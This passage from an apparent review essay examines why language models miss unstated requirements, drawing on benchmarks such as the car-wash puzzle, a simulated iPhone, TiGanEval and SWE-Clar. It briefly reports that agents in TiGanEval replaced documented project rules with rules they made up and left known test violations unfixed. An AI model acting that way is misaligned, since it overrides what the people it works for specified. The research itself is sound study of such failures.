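If the model has the fact about the car but gives it too little weight, making the model write down its goal first might help. Jo's first study tested this on Claude Sonnet 4.5 with STAR, a job interview template (Situation, Task, Action, Result). Without the template, the model was wrong in all 20 trials, and telling it to act as an expert adviser changed nothing. With the template, it was right in 17 of 20. When Jo instead supplied a profile saying that the user's car was parked in the driveway, the model was right in only 6 of 20.

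Stating the goal helped more than extra facts did. In all 17 correct responses, the "Task" line was mainly about the car, and in the three wrong ones it was about the person. This makes sense because once a model has written that the task is to get the car to the car wash, "drive" is the natural continuation.

The benefit disappeared in a realistic prompt. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) found that the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right in 100 of 100 trials with the short prompt. Jo then tested the model with the full prompt from InterviewMate, an interview-coaching program. That prompt contains the same template among more than 60 lines of other instructions. The model was right in 0 of 20 trials with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another.

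Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics" for pushing the model to answer before it reasons. In one separate trial, the response opened with "Short answer: Walk", worked through the template, noted that the car had to be there, and ended by recommending driving. This explanation is plausible, but the long prompt also included instructions to play a job candidate and keep most answers to 30–60 words. Jo didn't test prompts of intermediate length or move the template within the prompt, so we can't separate the effect of length from that of conflicting instructions. Jo also didn't test Sonnet 4.6 without the template, so we don't know how much the template contributed to its perfect score.

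The template failed on a smaller model even in a short prompt. *Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) collected 210 responses from Qwen3-8B, and 194 of them recommended walking. Neither the template, nor a long reasoning budget, nor saying where the car was parked brought the error rate below 85%.

Jo also used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal states, to look for signs that Qwen3-8B's answer was set before the model wrote it. Just before the recommendation appeared, the oracle output "walk" for 15 of 22 responses, compared with 4 of 23 readings on unrelated text. It also output "walk" for five of the six responses that went on to recommend driving. Walking may therefore be the model's default answer, which longer reasoning occasionally changes. But the samples are small, and the oracle was very sensitive to how Jo worded the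 question.

General instructions to think harder have had mixed results. Li and colleagues tried three on each of four models: reason step by step, list the necessary conditions, or break the goal into parts. Only one of the 12 combinations clearly improved selectivity, and only by 0.04. Listing conditions made GPT-5.4 act on absent constraints 5 percentage points more often and barely helped when the constraint was real. Wu and colleagues had more success with a prompt that told models to check first whether a task was feasible. But every request in SaliTrap is impossible, so we can't tell from their result whether the prompt also made models reject sensible requests.

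### Having knowledge and applying it

Here, a model has a piece of knowledge if it answers correctly when asked about it directly, and applies that knowledge if it uses it in a task that doesn't mention it. Wunderlich, Tang and Wu and colleagues all conclude that models have the relevant knowledge but fail to apply it.

Decent evidence supports this. When Sonnet 4.5 answered the bare question wrong, Jo asked how the car would get washed if the user was walking, and the model corrected itself 95% of the time. The follow-up is a leading question, as Jo acknowledges, but it doesn't supply the answer. In Wunderlich's test, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that the user might need to drive the car into the wash, but still chose walking.

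Wu and colleagues tested the idea more systematically, but only on responses from four models that had pointed out the problem and complied anyway. They asked the models about the underlying fact without the original task, and more than 90% of the new responses were correct. The models' knowledge was hardly in doubt in these cases, though, because the first responses had already mentioned the problem. It is more doubtful in responses that never mentioned the problem, which made up 59.7% of DeepSeek-R1's, but Wu and colleagues didn't retest those.

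The models gave the constraint some weight, but too little. In the sweeps over distance, needing the car lowered every model's preference for walking.

The models may have understood the question differently. Nobody would normally ask whether to walk if the car obviously had to come along, so a reader might suspect a trick or assume that the car is already there. Of 10,000 people who answered the same question for Wunderlich's test, 28.5% also chose walking. *The Carwash Test, Part II* describes a run in which DeepSeek R1 reached the right answer, then treated the question as a riddle and switched to "walk".

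*The Car Wash Test* uses Grice's maxims of conversation to argue the opposite. A cooperative listener assumes ordinary circumstances unless told otherwise, including that the user is with their car and that it runs, so the answer is to drive. The models' explanations also suggest they did not have a different situation in mind, because they mostly discuss distance and fuel.

Ambiguity may explain some wrong answers to the original puzzle, but models still make the error when the ambiguity is removed. Jo's profile put the car in the driveway, and Sonnet 4.5 was still wrong 70% of the time. CORE-100 excluded questions on which the raters disagreed, yet on its question about going across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the ten models chose driving only 46% of the time on average.

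### Newer models and real specifications

Some recent models have largely stopped making this kind of error, but others of similar age haven't. When Li and colleagues ran CORE-100 in July 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro satisfied the constraint every time an object had to be present. DeepSeek V4 Pro did so 96% of the time and GPT-5.4 only 47%.

Success can also depend on how the question is presented. Opper, the company behind the 53-model test, later placed the original question inside an unfinished piece of program code. Of 26 models, 15 chose walking, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, although Opus 4.7's explanation ended with the conclusion that the user must drive. Each model answered only once, so this is weak evidence about any one of them. The original wording is also less informative now that it is famous, and in another Opper poll, one model's answer cited web pages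 about the test. The newest models in these studies date from the first half of 2026, and later models may well do better.

None of the studies asked a model to write a specification, so applying their findings to software relies on analogy. The clinic's request emphasizes viewing results online and leaves confidentiality unstated. But a specification can include both the feature and the restriction, whereas walking and driving exclude each other. Nothing in the clinic's request counts against confidentiality in the way that the 50-metre distance counts against driving. Most of the clinic's implicit requirements also concern permissions and procedures, not the location of an object. In CORE-100, the models respected preconditions and procedural constraints more than 99% of the time when these applied. The car wash example may therefore make models look worse at writing specifications than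 they are.

In other ways, though, specifications are harder. The puzzle names both options, so the model only has to compare them, but the clinic's request never mentions other patients' results, so the model has to raise that question itself, along with dozens of others. Prompts used in practice also tend to resemble InterviewMate's more than a bare puzzle, with rules about format and style that compete to influence the output. As with the file servers, models may add security controls only when somebody asks.

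A direct test could use the paired design of CORE-100. Researchers would first ask a model whether one patient may open another's results, to confirm that it can state the rule. They would then request two specifications, one for the clinic's results portal and one for a page with its opening hours. A model that applies the rule correctly would restrict access to the results and leave the opening hours public.

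## Unfamiliar scenarios and domains

The clinic and the car wash are familiar settings, so a model that misses a requirement there has probably read the relevant fact many times. Developers also ask models to specify software for trades and places that few documents describe. This is harder, and how much harder depends on whether the requirement is unfamiliar too or only the setting is.

| Demand on the model | Example | What the designer must know |
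|---|---|---|
| Familiar requirement, familiar domain | A clinic's website shows patients only their own test results | Medical confidentiality |
| Familiar requirement, new domain | A youth sports club sends its roster to a tournament organiser without the children's home addresses | The general rule against sharing more personal data than the recipient needs |
| Requirement peculiar to the new domain | An aircraft's operating system treats DEADLINE_MISSED as an invalid code when it arrives through the service for reporting application errors | The avionics standard that sets this rule |

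The roster comes from a benchmark in *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026). The aircraft rule comes from ARINC 653, a standard that Darif, Benlagote and El Boussaidi used to test language models in *Evaluating Template- and Model-Guided LLMs for Requirements Specification*. A designer who has never worked with a sports club can still get the roster right by thinking about other kinds of personal data. Experience with other software would not reveal the aircraft rule, so the designer has to look it up.

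Developers of commercial models keep their training data secret, so researchers can't be sure which domains are new to a model. Most researchers therefore hide requirements in simulated settings, alter familiar tasks, or give models documents about a specialised field to see whether the models' output improves.

### A simulated phone with hidden rules

Sirdeshmukh and Wetter of Labelbox, which supplies AI training data, built 205 scenarios set on a simulated iPhone. In each one, an agent receives a short request and a list of apps and settings. It has to check their current state itself and can't ask the user anything. The request always leaves out something the user would expect. In 70 scenarios this is an unstated goal, and in 56 it is the need to avoid irreversible harm, such as deleting a file that has no backup. Another 46 concern privacy, and 33 concern accessibility, such as for users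 with poor eyesight.

In one scenario, the user wants to share a colleague's AirPods so that each of them can listen to a podcast through one earbud. Besides connecting the AirPods, the agent has to switch on mono audio, because stereo sends different sound to each ear. It also has to centre the phone's audio balance, which strongly favours the right ear. A hidden rule pauses the podcast whenever the mono setting changes, so the agent has to start it again. GPT-5 did all of this in eight steps.

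Each scenario is a text file, and Claude Opus 4.5 simulates the phone. It has access to the hidden rules but not the grading criteria. In repeated trials, it responded identically to the same action 93.3% of the time. GPT-5.2 then grades the agent's actions and the final state of the phone, usually against three to five criteria. The agent passes a scenario only if it meets all of them.

The best of the 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, passed 48.3% of the scenarios, although it met 72.7% of the criteria in an average one. Labelbox's *Implicit intelligence* (2026), a leaderboard for the same scenarios, adds several later models:

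| Model | Scenarios passed | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5% | 4.0 |
| GPT-5 | 44.9% | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 20.5% | 3.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.7% | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.3% | 4.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39.5% | 4.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.7% | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.4% | 4.6 |

Each pass rate has a margin of error of 5 to 7 percentage points. Newer versions often did worse than older ones, and the drop from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 is far too large to be due to chance. The drop from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 is less certain because their margins overlap. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter report that DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, did worse than its general-purpose model, V3.1, but R1 ranks higher on the leaderboard, so that comparison is unreliable.

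The number of steps may explain part of this pattern. Among the four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, those that took more steps passed more scenarios, as we would expect if the weaker ones stopped checking too early. But extra steps don't guarantee success, since Gemini 3 Flash averaged 5.9 steps and passed only 30.2% of scenarios.

Letting models think for longer before acting made little difference. Across six models, the pass rate changed by between −3.4 and +1.5 percentage points, which is within the margin of error. Labelbox's table shows a fall of half a point for Claude Sonnet 4.5, although Labelbox credits longer reasoning with an 18.2-point gain for that model.

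### What the agents overlooked

Sirdeshmukh and Wetter examined 156 runs in which the agent met some but not all of the criteria, focusing on cases where it could have found the missing information by checking. Many agents acted before checking. In one scenario, a user wanted captions during a lecture whose audio was playing through an Apple TV, but most agents turned on captions on the phone instead of the Apple TV. In scenarios like this, agents failed 73% of the time to check where the audio was playing.

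Agents also switched on a feature without adjusting the other settings it depends on. In the AirPods scenario, 89% turned on mono audio but only 11% also centred the balance. A third common mistake was leaving temporary changes in place. One user asked for less on-screen motion while editing a video, and the calendar showed when the session would end. When a request implied a temporary change, 64% of agents made no plan to undo it.

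These mistakes seem to come from missing facts about the particular situation rather than gaps in general knowledge. Training data that covers iPhones surely mentions that they can play sound through other devices. The model lacked a fact about this phone, which it could have found by checking. An agent extending a clinic's existing website faces the same problem if the database marks some results as awaiting a doctor's review.

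One scenario does depend on specialised knowledge. The phone is set to Swahili, which its live captions don't support, and the grading criteria require the agent to choose British English as the closest alternative for Kenya. Agents missed this 88% of the time. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter concede that the scenario may test knowledge of Apple's software more than the ability to infer what a user wants.

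Some of the other criteria look more like client choices. One user asks for fewer distractions while reading, and the agent turns off background ocean sounds. The criteria require the agent to turn the sounds back on afterwards, but a user might reasonably prefer silence. Two experts had to approve every scenario to guard against one person's odd expectations. But Sirdeshmukh and Wetter acknowledge that expectations about sharing personal data vary between cultures, and they report no scores for people attempting the same scenarios.

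### Why the pass rate is not a base rate

The 48.3% figure comes from deliberately difficult scenarios, so it doesn't measure how often models handle everyday requests correctly. A language model drafted the scenarios and made them harder whenever a strong model succeeded at them. After human review, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept a scenario only if at least one frontier model scored 70% or less and at least one scored 100%.

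Suppose that 5% of ordinary requests were as hard as these scenarios, and that GPT-5.2-pro handled all the others correctly. Its overall failure rate would then be

0.05 × (1 − 0.483) ≈ 0.026

or about 2.6%. The 5% is invented, and nobody has measured the real share. The selection also removed scenarios that every model failed, so it didn't only make the set harder.

Selecting scenarios by model failures may also have distorted comparisons between models. Opus 4.5's failures helped decide which scenarios were kept, while Opus 4.6 was released too late to be used in the selection. Part of Opus 4.6's lead over Opus 4.5 could therefore come from the selection. The selection can't explain why Opus 4.7 scored lower than Opus 4.6, because neither model was used in it.

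Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, analysed 100 real conversations between users and coding agents. In 56 of them, the first instruction left out a requirement that later proved necessary. By their count, an agent could have inferred from the project itself 52% of the useful requirements that users added later.

### The same task with every requirement stated

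An agent can fail one of the phone scenarios because it misses the requirement or because it can't carry out the task. Liu and colleagues separate these causes in their own benchmark, TiGanEval, by also giving each model a version of the task with every requirement written out.

In one of their examples, an online shop's checkout keeps timing out, and the owner asks for a module that retries the payment. The shop's logs show that most timed-out payments actually went through and only the confirmation was lost. A module that simply retries will charge those customers twice. The owner doesn't know this, so couldn't have mentioned it. Any programmer knows that a shop should charge for an order only once, but the agent has to read the logs to see that retrying would break this rule.

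TiGanEval has 40 software tasks and 24 research tasks, each with five requirements. The short instruction never covers more than two of them, and in 39% of tasks it covers none. Let r_i equal 1 if the agent meets requirement i and 0 if it doesn't. The outcome of a task is

U = r_1 × r_2 × r_3 × r_4 × r_5

so a single miss makes the whole task a failure. These are the results for three of the models on their first attempt:

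| Model | Requirements met, all stated | Requirements met, short instruction | Tasks completed, all stated | Tasks completed, short instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 88.8% | 48.8% | 64.1% | 10.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 92.2% | 68.8% | 75.0% | 21.9% |
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 94.1% | 69.4% | 81.3% | 28.1% |

With the short instruction, the completion rates of all eight frontier models fell by 53 to 67 percentage points. All-or-nothing scoring makes the drop larger, but the share of individual requirements the models met also fell by 23 to 43 points. The models could usually do the work when told what it was. None of the eight came from Anthropic or Google, and Liu and colleagues don't report how well human programmers do with the short instruction.

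Liu and colleagues also audited 100 failed runs, including some by four smaller models. In 72 of them, the agent mishandled evidence about what the task required. In 25 runs it replaced a documented project rule with one it made up, and in 21 it never fixed the violation, even though it ran a test that showed it. Another 24 runs broke down, for example because the agent kept repeating the same action.

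The models did worse when they had to find a requirement by reading. With the short instruction, they achieved 56% to 81% of their full-information score on software tasks and 30% to 66% on research tasks. Liu and colleagues explain that breaking a software requirement often produces a visible error when the program runs, whereas a poorly controlled experiment runs without one. The clinic's website may be more like the research tasks, since a missing confidentiality check causes no error.

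Models met 16 to 34 percentage points more of the requirements when they were allowed to infer them from the project than when they were told to follow the request literally. Adding a separate planning phase didn't raise the completion rate of any of the three models Liu and colleagues tried it on. The agents often stopped exploring too early, then carried out a plan that covered only part of the task.

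### Deciding whether to look

A more specific step might work better than a general plan. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AURA*, built an agent that first estimates how far a user's real need is from the literal question. Someone who asks "where is Lin Wei?" may want to know whether she is free to talk. The agent expresses this gap as a number g between 0 and 1, which limits how many checks it may make before answering:

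| Gap g | Maximum checks |
|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 1 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 2 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 3 |
| 0.8 and above | 5 |

The agent also suggests which checks to make. Li and colleagues tested it with 100 questions about characters in a simulated town, allowing no more than three checks. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how well it covered the unstated need. A model that answered only from what was visible scored 0.223. One that could make checks but didn't estimate the gap scored 0.733, and AURA scored 0.804. Most of the improvement therefore came from being able to make checks.

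A simpler version, which kept the limit on checks but replaced AURA's suggestions with a fixed order, did even better, at 0.827. Deciding whether to check was useful, but AURA's suggestions about where to check made the results slightly worse.

This is limited evidence for anything outside the simulated town. The main experiments used GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, to answer the questions and grade the answers. On a smaller set of 25 questions, AURA's advantage over the model without a gap estimate shrank from 0.163 to an insignificant 0.035 when Li and colleagues removed the worked examples from the prompt. They found no benefit on three outside benchmarks. Human raters also judged AURA's answers less accurate than those of the model without a gap estimate. Li and colleagues acknowledge that AURA's answers contain more information but that more of it is unsupported. A model that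 did the same in a specification would add unsupported assumptions along with the missing requirements.

### Changing a familiar task

A model's correct answer on a familiar task may come from understanding or only from memorization. One way to tell which is to change the task slightly so that the memorized answer becomes wrong.

Doubts about whether neural networks generalise are older than today's language models. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) traces them to work by Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni in 2018, which found that networks could learn a set of commands without learning rules for combining them in new ways. Later researchers found that models trained on "A is B" often failed to learn that B is A. In 2023, Tomer Ullman made trivial changes to a well-known psychology test about what people believe, and language models failed the changed versions. These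 results are now mainly of historical interest because developers have long since replaced the models involved.

Newer models still make errors of this kind. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) made well-known puzzles trivially easy. Even models that reasoned before answering gave the original puzzle's solution about a fifth of the time. When the researchers moved the easy versions into a different story, models sometimes did better than on the original puzzles, which suggests that the familiar wording was misleading them. Newer models did better overall. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested eleven models on 149 variations of 25 classic logic puzzles. The models solved nearly all the originals but did significantly worse than people on the variations.

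Fascendini and colleagues did something similar with 30 riddles. In one, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so there is nothing to explain beyond counting the days. They gave both versions of every riddle to nine models ten times, and gave 100 people six items each:

| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
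|---|---|---|
| Nine models, average | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

Models had looked for a trick in 90.8% of their wrong answers to altered riddles. To check whether memorisation was responsible, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of every original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version.

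The models might have done better with extended reasoning, which they didn't use. Gemini 3.1 Pro had only a small drop between the two versions, so the weakness isn't universal. The altered riddles are also strange, and a reader could reasonably suspect a trick in some of them, though the people in the experiment usually took them literally.

*Knowledge-Driven Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) tested ten language models on a task closer to software specification. They had to draw up process models, which describe the steps of a business process and their order, from evidence about ordinary and deliberately unusual processes. The language models tended to describe how such a process generally works, even when the evidence contradicted it. Even excluding the answers that were completely wrong, they described unusual processes much less accurately than ordinary ones.

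Familiar knowledge can also introduce errors. Suppose a clinic lets a nurse release routine results before a doctor has seen them. Even if the clinic has described this procedure, a model might write a specification that requires the doctor to see the results first, because that order is more common. The specification would look sensible to anyone who didn't know the clinic. Some agents in TiGanEval made much the same mistake when they replaced documented rules with their own.

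A designer who moves to a new domain therefore has to keep the requirements that still apply and drop those that don't. Most tests of altered puzzles measure only the second skill, because they penalise a model for relying on what it remembers. The sports roster requires the first skill, so a model that does poorly on altered riddles could still specify that children's addresses shouldn't be sent out.

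### Supplying domain knowledge

If models miss requirements in specialised fields because they lack knowledge of the field, giving them documents about it should help. *Context-Aware LLMs for Healthcare Requirements Engineering* (Resendez, Hornback and colleagues, 2026) tried this for a system that would let European institutions work with health and genetic data while protecting patients' privacy. Experts had already spent 18 months compiling 366 requirements for it, using research literature and input from about 60 people.

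The researchers asked GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro to write requirements for the same system. They gave each model no documents, a summary of the project proposal, or research literature, and either assigned it no role or told it to act as a paediatrician or a geneticist. They ran each of the 27 combinations 50 times, for 1,350 outputs.

To compare the results with the experts' list, they turned each requirement into a vector, a list of numbers representing its meaning. They counted a generated requirement g as a match if its cosine similarity to some expert requirement e was at least 0.70, where 1 means that the two vectors point in the same direction. If G is the set of generated requirements and E the experts' set, the score is

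|{g ∈ G : cos(g, e) ≥ 0.70 for some e ∈ E}| / |G|

The average score ranged from 0.58% to 5.33%, depending on the combination of model, role and documents. The highest score came from Gemini in the role of a geneticist with no documents. Without documents, Gemini wrote about 22 requirements at a time, so even this score amounts to roughly one match per list. The roles had little effect on the scores. Documents didn't clearly improve the scores either, and mainly made the lists shorter. Models wrote about 3.4 times as many requirements with no documents as with the research literature.

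This is weak evidence that missing knowledge isn't the problem, because the score measures the share of generated requirements that resemble the experts', not how many of the experts' 366 requirements the models missed. A model that generated only one requirement would score 100% if it matched. If the score stays the same while the lists get shorter, the models produce fewer matches in total.

The scores are also so low that the threshold is suspect. "Patients see only their own results" and "the system enforces access rules for each record" could describe the same obligation in words too different to count as a match. The experts also settled some of their requirements through workshops and negotiation, so the list probably includes client choices that no document could have contained. Resendez and colleagues acknowledge that the similarity score misses some of what distinguishes expert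 requirements, and that presenting the documents differently might have worked better.

The avionics study has a clearer measure but a narrower task. Darif and colleagues gave models 98 requirements from ARINC 653 and asked them to rewrite each one in a fixed format that states the conditions and a single action. Some had to be split, so the correct answer had 146 requirements. The researchers ran 138 experiments with GPT-5.4 and two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. In some experiments they added passages from the standard, and in others a domain model of its concepts.

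They combined three measures into an overall score:

score = 0.2 × splitting + 0.4 × format + 0.4 × content

These measure whether the model divided the requirement correctly, chose the right sentence patterns and filled them with the right terms. GPT-5.4 did best throughout. The table gives its best score for each kind of help, on requirements for handling errors and for communication between processes:

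| What GPT-5.4 received | Error handling | Communication |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Passages from the standard | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| The whole domain model | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Eight worked examples | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Eight examples and the domain model | 0.71 | 0.81 |

The domain model improved on plain passages by only 2.8% and 1.5%, which Darif and colleagues consider too little to justify building one. Worked examples helped much more with the communication requirements, and adding the domain model to the examples made the scores slightly worse.

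The researchers took the examples from the same set of requirements and chose those most similar to the requirement at hand, so the examples taught the model the expected wording as well as the task. This wording mattered a great deal because the scoring program marked "error" as wrong if the reference answer was "detected error". Extra knowledge sometimes made the small models perform worse. For example, when given the domain model, Llama turned a general statement about how processes exchange messages into a rule about setting a particular parameter that the original never mentioned.

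Neither study supports the idea that missing domain knowledge is the main problem, but neither tests it well. The healthcare scores were too close to zero to show much improvement, and the avionics task started from written requirements, which a model can rewrite without discovering anything the client left out.

Liu and colleagues provide better evidence, because they tested models with the same information in two forms. The frontier models completed 3% to 28% of tasks when the information was in the project's code and records, and 61% to 83% when it was in a list of requirements. For these tasks, at least, the models often failed to turn the facts available to them into requirements.

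That result can't establish why models miss rules like the one about DEADLINE_MISSED. A model that has never seen the standard can't infer this rule, so missing knowledge must explain some omissions in specialised fields. Giving the model the standard supplies that knowledge, but the model still has to find the rule among hundreds of pages and recognise that it applies.

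## Guessing instead of asking

A model cannot fill some gaps in a specification from what it knows or from any document it can find. For example, medical knowledge does not determine whether patients should get an email when a result arrives, and the clinic's files may not either.

When a request leaves out a detail, a model can infer it from the rest of the request and domain knowledge, ask the client, or pick an answer without telling anyone. Readers of the finished specification can't tell which details were inferred and which were picked, because both are written as plain statements of what the software does. *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (2026) gives the example of a request to make a database query "fast". A colleague would probably ask how fast and under what workload, while a coding agent may decide both itself and return code that looks finished.

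### When a question is worth asking

Questions take up the client's time, so a designer shouldn't ask about everything. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply a standard rule from decision theory. Let b be the designer's current beliefs about what the client wants, V(b) the expected value of the best choice given those beliefs, and b_y the beliefs after hearing answer y. The value of question q is

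VoI(q) = Σ p(y | q, b) V(b_y) − V(b)

summed over the possible answers. The question is worth asking if this exceeds its cost. If the answer would settle the matter completely, the rule becomes simpler: ask when the expected cost of the best guess is greater than the cost of the question.

Take the client choice of whether a test result appears at once or only after a doctor has read it. Let p be the probability that the clinic wants a doctor to read it first, and let one question to the clinic cost 1. If the software releases results at once against the clinic's wishes, a patient might learn of a cancer diagnosis from a screen, so set that cost at 100. If it holds results back unnecessarily, patients wait until somebody changes the setting, at a cost of 10. (All these numbers are invented.)

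| Option | Expected cost | Expected cost if p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Release results at once | 100p | 70 |
| Hold results for a doctor | 10(1 − p) | 3 |
| Ask the clinic | 1 | 1 |

The best guess is to hold the results, but this has an expected loss of 3, so asking is better. The designer should ask whenever p is between 0.01 and 0.9. Above 0.9, holding the results without asking is safe enough. Releasing them without asking is justified only when p is below 0.01, because wrongly releasing them is much worse than wrongly holding them.

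For the email notice, however, the designer should choose without asking. Even if the clinic is equally likely to want it or not, a wrong guess might mean a loss of only 0.5, since anyone can switch the notice off later. The expected loss is then 0.25. The specification should still record the choice in one sentence so the clinic can correct it.

*Act or Clarify?* (2026) proposes that people decide whether to ask in much the same way, with uncertainty mattering most when mistakes have serious consequences. Dong and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash estimate the probabilities and apply the rule in guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. The rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 settings. In the guessing tasks, though, the model chose from a known list of 100 animals or 15 diseases, whereas a designer has no list of what the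 clinic's request leaves open.

The rule can therefore fail in two ways. A model that is wrongly 95% sure the clinic wants a doctor to read results first will calculate an expected cost of 0.5 and not ask. A model that never thinks of the question will not apply the rule at all.

Sometimes the answer is already on file. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, add searching the records as another option. If r is the probability that the records contain the answer, and α is the chance that one search finds it when it is there, the chance that the next search succeeds after k failures is

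q(k) = rα(1 − α)^k / (1 − r + r(1 − α)^k)

With r = 0.6 and α = 0.5, the first search has a 30% chance of success, the second 21% and the third 14%. At some point, asking becomes better than searching again. Wang and colleagues also show that an agent with other work to do may benefit from asking early, because the client can answer while the agent works.

### What an expert would not ask

An expert designing the clinic's portal wouldn't ask whether patients may read each other's results, whether they may alter a result, or whether the system should log who changed a record. A question is worth asking only if some plausible client in the field would give a different answer. Suppose one clinic in 10,000 wanted patients to see each other's results, and wrongly restricting access caused 10 units of trouble. Restricting access without asking would then cause 0.001 units on average, far less than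 asking would. A leak would be a disaster, which is a reason to build the restriction. High stakes justify a question only when the designer's best guess might be wrong.

The expert would still ask about the timing of results, unless the law sets it, and whether "staff" includes the receptionist. Even when a rule is settled, an exception may still be unclear, such as whether a parent may open a teenager's results.

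Most studies of clarification treat everything missing from the first request as a hidden or implicit requirement, so their scores mix the client's choices with requirements that a good designer would infer.

### How often a model's guess is right

In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how often models meet unstated requirements. For each of three tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions), they compiled 20 requirements that human annotators considered important. Every prompt stated ten of these, and the researchers checked the output against all 20. They counted an unstated requirement as guessed if at least 98% of a model's outputs met it.

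GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B guessed 41.1% of unstated requirements on average. They did best on format, at 70.7%, perhaps because developers train models to produce tidy answers whatever the task. They did worst, at 22.9%, on conditional requirements, such as warning a traveller about the weather. Many of the clinic's access rules are also conditional, since they matter only when someone requests another person's record.

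The 98% threshold is strict, so models still met many of the other requirements some of the time. On average, models met a requirement 22.6 percentage points less often when the prompt left it out.

The guesses were also unstable. How often a model met a requirement varied more than twice as much from prompt to prompt when the requirement was unstated. When the researchers switched to another version of the same model, the success rate fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o, for example, was 48% less likely than the May version to produce output that was easy to skim. A developer who had relied on skimmable output without asking for it would have had no instruction to check the new version against.

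Developers can easily miss such failures. If a requirement applies to a share p_r of cases, the software violates it in a share p_v of those, and the developer notices a share p_n of violations, then finding the problem with 95% probability takes

N = log(0.05) / log(1 − p_r p_v p_n)

inspected examples. With p_r = 0.2, p_v = 0.5 and p_n = 1, that is 29. A developer who tests the clinic's portal with a single patient account never requests anyone else's results, so p_r is zero and no amount of testing will reveal the leak.

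Stating every requirement in the prompt also had a drawback. Models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one stated, but GPT-4o's average fell to 85.0% when the prompt stated 19. These models are now old, and newer ones may guess better and follow longer lists more reliably. The 41.1% figure also includes matters of taste, such as using analogies, so it isn't a rate for implicit requirements in software.

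### Freelance jobs with a simulated client

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on complete software projects. It adapted 100 tasks from freelance jobs on Upwork that had each paid at least $4,000. GPT-6 Astra read the original conversations between clients and freelancers and extracted the requirements that mattered for delivery, including some that the client had only implied. Two reviewers with industry experience checked the tasks.

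A coding agent starts with an incomplete request and some project files. It can question a client played by GPT-5.6 Luna, which knows the complete requirements but answers only what the agent asks. Another agent checks each reply before the coding agent sees it. The coding agent can ask any number of questions and decides when to stop.

The researchers then start two separate runs from the same conversation. In one, the agent writes the software, which must pass every acceptance test to count as a success. In the other, the agent answers questions about what the client wants. There are 512 questions in all, about five per task, and each earns 1 point for a correct answer or 0.5 for a partially correct one. The runs are separate so that the questions don't give hints to the agent writing the code.

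| Model | Tasks passed (implementation score) | Requirement questions (clarification score) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67% | 87.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63% | 84.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60% | 84.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57% | 78.1% |
| Qwen-3.8 Max | 55% | 81.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 54% | 76.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 49% | 76.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49% | 71.8% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 39% | 73.2% |

The two scores correlate at 0.89 across the nine models. A more capable model would probably do better at both, so the correlation doesn't show that better questions produce better software.

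A comparison within models is more informative. Li and colleagues gave two of them the same tasks with no client to question, with the usual conversation, and with the complete requirements from the start:

| Model | No client | Conversation with client | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Without a client to ask, the models had to guess, and they almost never got a whole project right. Luna met 37.5% of the individual requirements, but missing one is enough to fail a task. Talking to the client closed 62% of the gap between guessing and having complete requirements for Luna, and 52% for GLM-5.3 Flash. Even with complete requirements, the models failed at least a quarter of the tasks, for reasons other than missing information.

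The agents also stopped asking too soon. When the agent ended the conversation, the client had fully disclosed only 33.6% to 53.7% of the initially hidden requirements, depending on the model. These figures exclude unusually short and long conversations. The clarification scores are higher because they include requirements from the original request, give half credit for partial answers, and count anything the agent worked out from the files.

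The instructions told the agents to ask about missing details, so the results don't show how often they would ask unprompted. Real clients might volunteer information that the simulated client withheld. GPT-6 Astra, which ranked first, had helped write the questions and tests, and this may have given it an advantage. No human freelancers attempted the tasks for comparison.

### Requirements a model understood but didn't build

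An agent can get the right answer from a client and still fail to build it into the software. For 6.1% to 7.8% of the 512 requirements, depending on the model, the agent explained the requirement correctly but wrote code that failed the corresponding test.

In one task, Luna correctly explained that the program should report an error if its historical data was malformed, but return an empty result if the data was valid but empty. Its code began by converting whatever it received into a list. This turned an invalid empty input into a valid empty list, so the program never reported the error. The explanation and the code came from separate runs, so we can't be sure that Luna had identified the rule in the run that produced the code.

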